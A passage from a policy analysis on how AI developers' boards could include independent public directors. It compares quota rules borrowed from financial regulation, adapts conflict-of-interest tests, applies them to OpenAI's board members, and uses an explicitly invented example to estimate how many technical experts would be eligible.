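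If this body certified directors anyway, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would help judge one another's candidates. All three would benefit from a lenient standard, a long-standing concern about exchange members policing one another. They might also be too strict with newcomers. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations. Giving competitors power over one another's boards would add to his reasons for concern.

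The body could more safely take on a narrower task, such as collecting and publishing directors' shareholdings, grants and past jobs in a standard form. A regulator or court could then decide what those facts mean for a director's independence.

### Quotas on a seven-seat board

Existing financial rules suggest several possible quotas for a developer's board. Each share rounds up to a whole number of directors. The figures in the last column apply if every director attends and has one vote.

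| Quota | Share of seven seats | Public directors needed | Power if they vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, as at EU clearing houses | 2.33 | 3 | Need one more vote to pass or block anything |
| 35%, as at US futures exchanges | 2.45 | 3 | Need one more vote to pass or block anything |
| Half | 3.5 | 4 | Can pass or block anything |
| 75%, as the SEC wanted for mutual funds | 5.25 | 6 | Can do so even if two of them disagree |

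On this board, quotas of one third and 35% both require three public directors, or 43% of the seats. The important step is from three to four, which gives public directors a majority. A quota of 75% leaves room for only one other director, probably the chief executive, so founders and investors would have to give up their seats or enlarge the board.

Board size affects what each quota requires. On an eight-seat board, a quota of half means four public directors, who can block a proposal but cannot pass one on their own. Quotas of one third and 35% both require three public directors on a board of eight, but on a board of nine the 35% quota requires four. OpenAI's company board has nine members, and Not For Private Gain lists no commercial interest for three of them. If those three were its only public directors, the board would meet the one-third quota but not the 35% one.

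### Adapting the public-director test

The CFTC's list of disqualifying ties suits an exchange, whose members might want weak supervision. At an AI developer, those who might want it are large customers, suppliers, investors and others whose income depends on the industry. The table shows how a regulator could adapt the list. As at an exchange, candidates with none of the listed ties would still face a general test of whether any other relationship could affect their judgement.

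| Candidate | CFTC list since 2009 | Possible rule for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Executive of a customer | Excluded if the customer is a member of the exchange | Excluded if the customer's own products depend on the developer's models; otherwise the certifier decides |
| Employee or director of a chip or cloud supplier | Excluded for legal, accounting or consulting payments above $100,000 a year | Excluded |
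| Investor | No separate entry | Excluded if they hold or represent a stake in any AI developer or major supplier, except through a broad fund |
| Researcher with a grant | No separate entry | Excluded if developers fund their work with more than $100,000 a year; the certifier decides about gifts to their university |
| Former employee | Excluded for one year | Excluded for three years, and for as long as they own shares in a developer |

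The adapted rules cover ties to any developer, so they test independence from the industry as well as from one company. They should also cover the ties of close relatives. Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, and a rule about payments from OpenAI would have missed that conflict. Fan and Nguyen also record that Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky founded, had given OpenAI $30 million. Because that money went to the company rather than the director, a regulator might want to ask about large gifts in either direction.

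At OpenAI, these rules would exclude Altman because he is an employee and Taylor because his company builds its products on OpenAI's models. They would probably also exclude Ogunlesi, whose firm has a share in a fund for AI data centres. D'Angelo would be excluded if he still owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras or if Quora's products depended on OpenAI's models. The three directors with no listed interest would pass this part of the test. Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's services, so the certifier would have to decide whether they qualify. With a 35% quota, the board would need at least one of them to qualify. If OpenAI's board made that decision itself, it would have to choose between accepting a colleague as independent and recruiting a new director.

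A strict independence test could leave too few technical experts eligible for boards. Suppose 200 people could properly assess a frontier developer's safety evidence. This number and the breakdown below are invented to show how the details of the rule affect the number of eligible experts.

| Main tie | People | Left if any tie disqualifies | Left under the adapted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for an AI developer | 90 | 0 | 0 |
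| Works for a major supplier, dependent customer or investor | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Used to work for a developer | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Receives research money from a developer | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| None of these | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **200** | **15** | **37** |

Five developers with seven-seat boards would need 15 public directors under a 35% quota. Fan and Nguyen's committee of three experts at each developer would also need 15 people. If all of them had to be technical experts and any tie disqualified a candidate, only 15 people would be eligible, and all of them would have to accept. The adapted rules would leave 37 candidates for those seats, but a 75% quota would require 30 directors.

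Most public directors do not need to be AI researchers. Putting one technical expert on each board would require only five people, and even the strictest test leaves three candidates for each of those seats. The other public directors could come from medicine, aviation, law or nuclear safety, and have technical staff who report to them.
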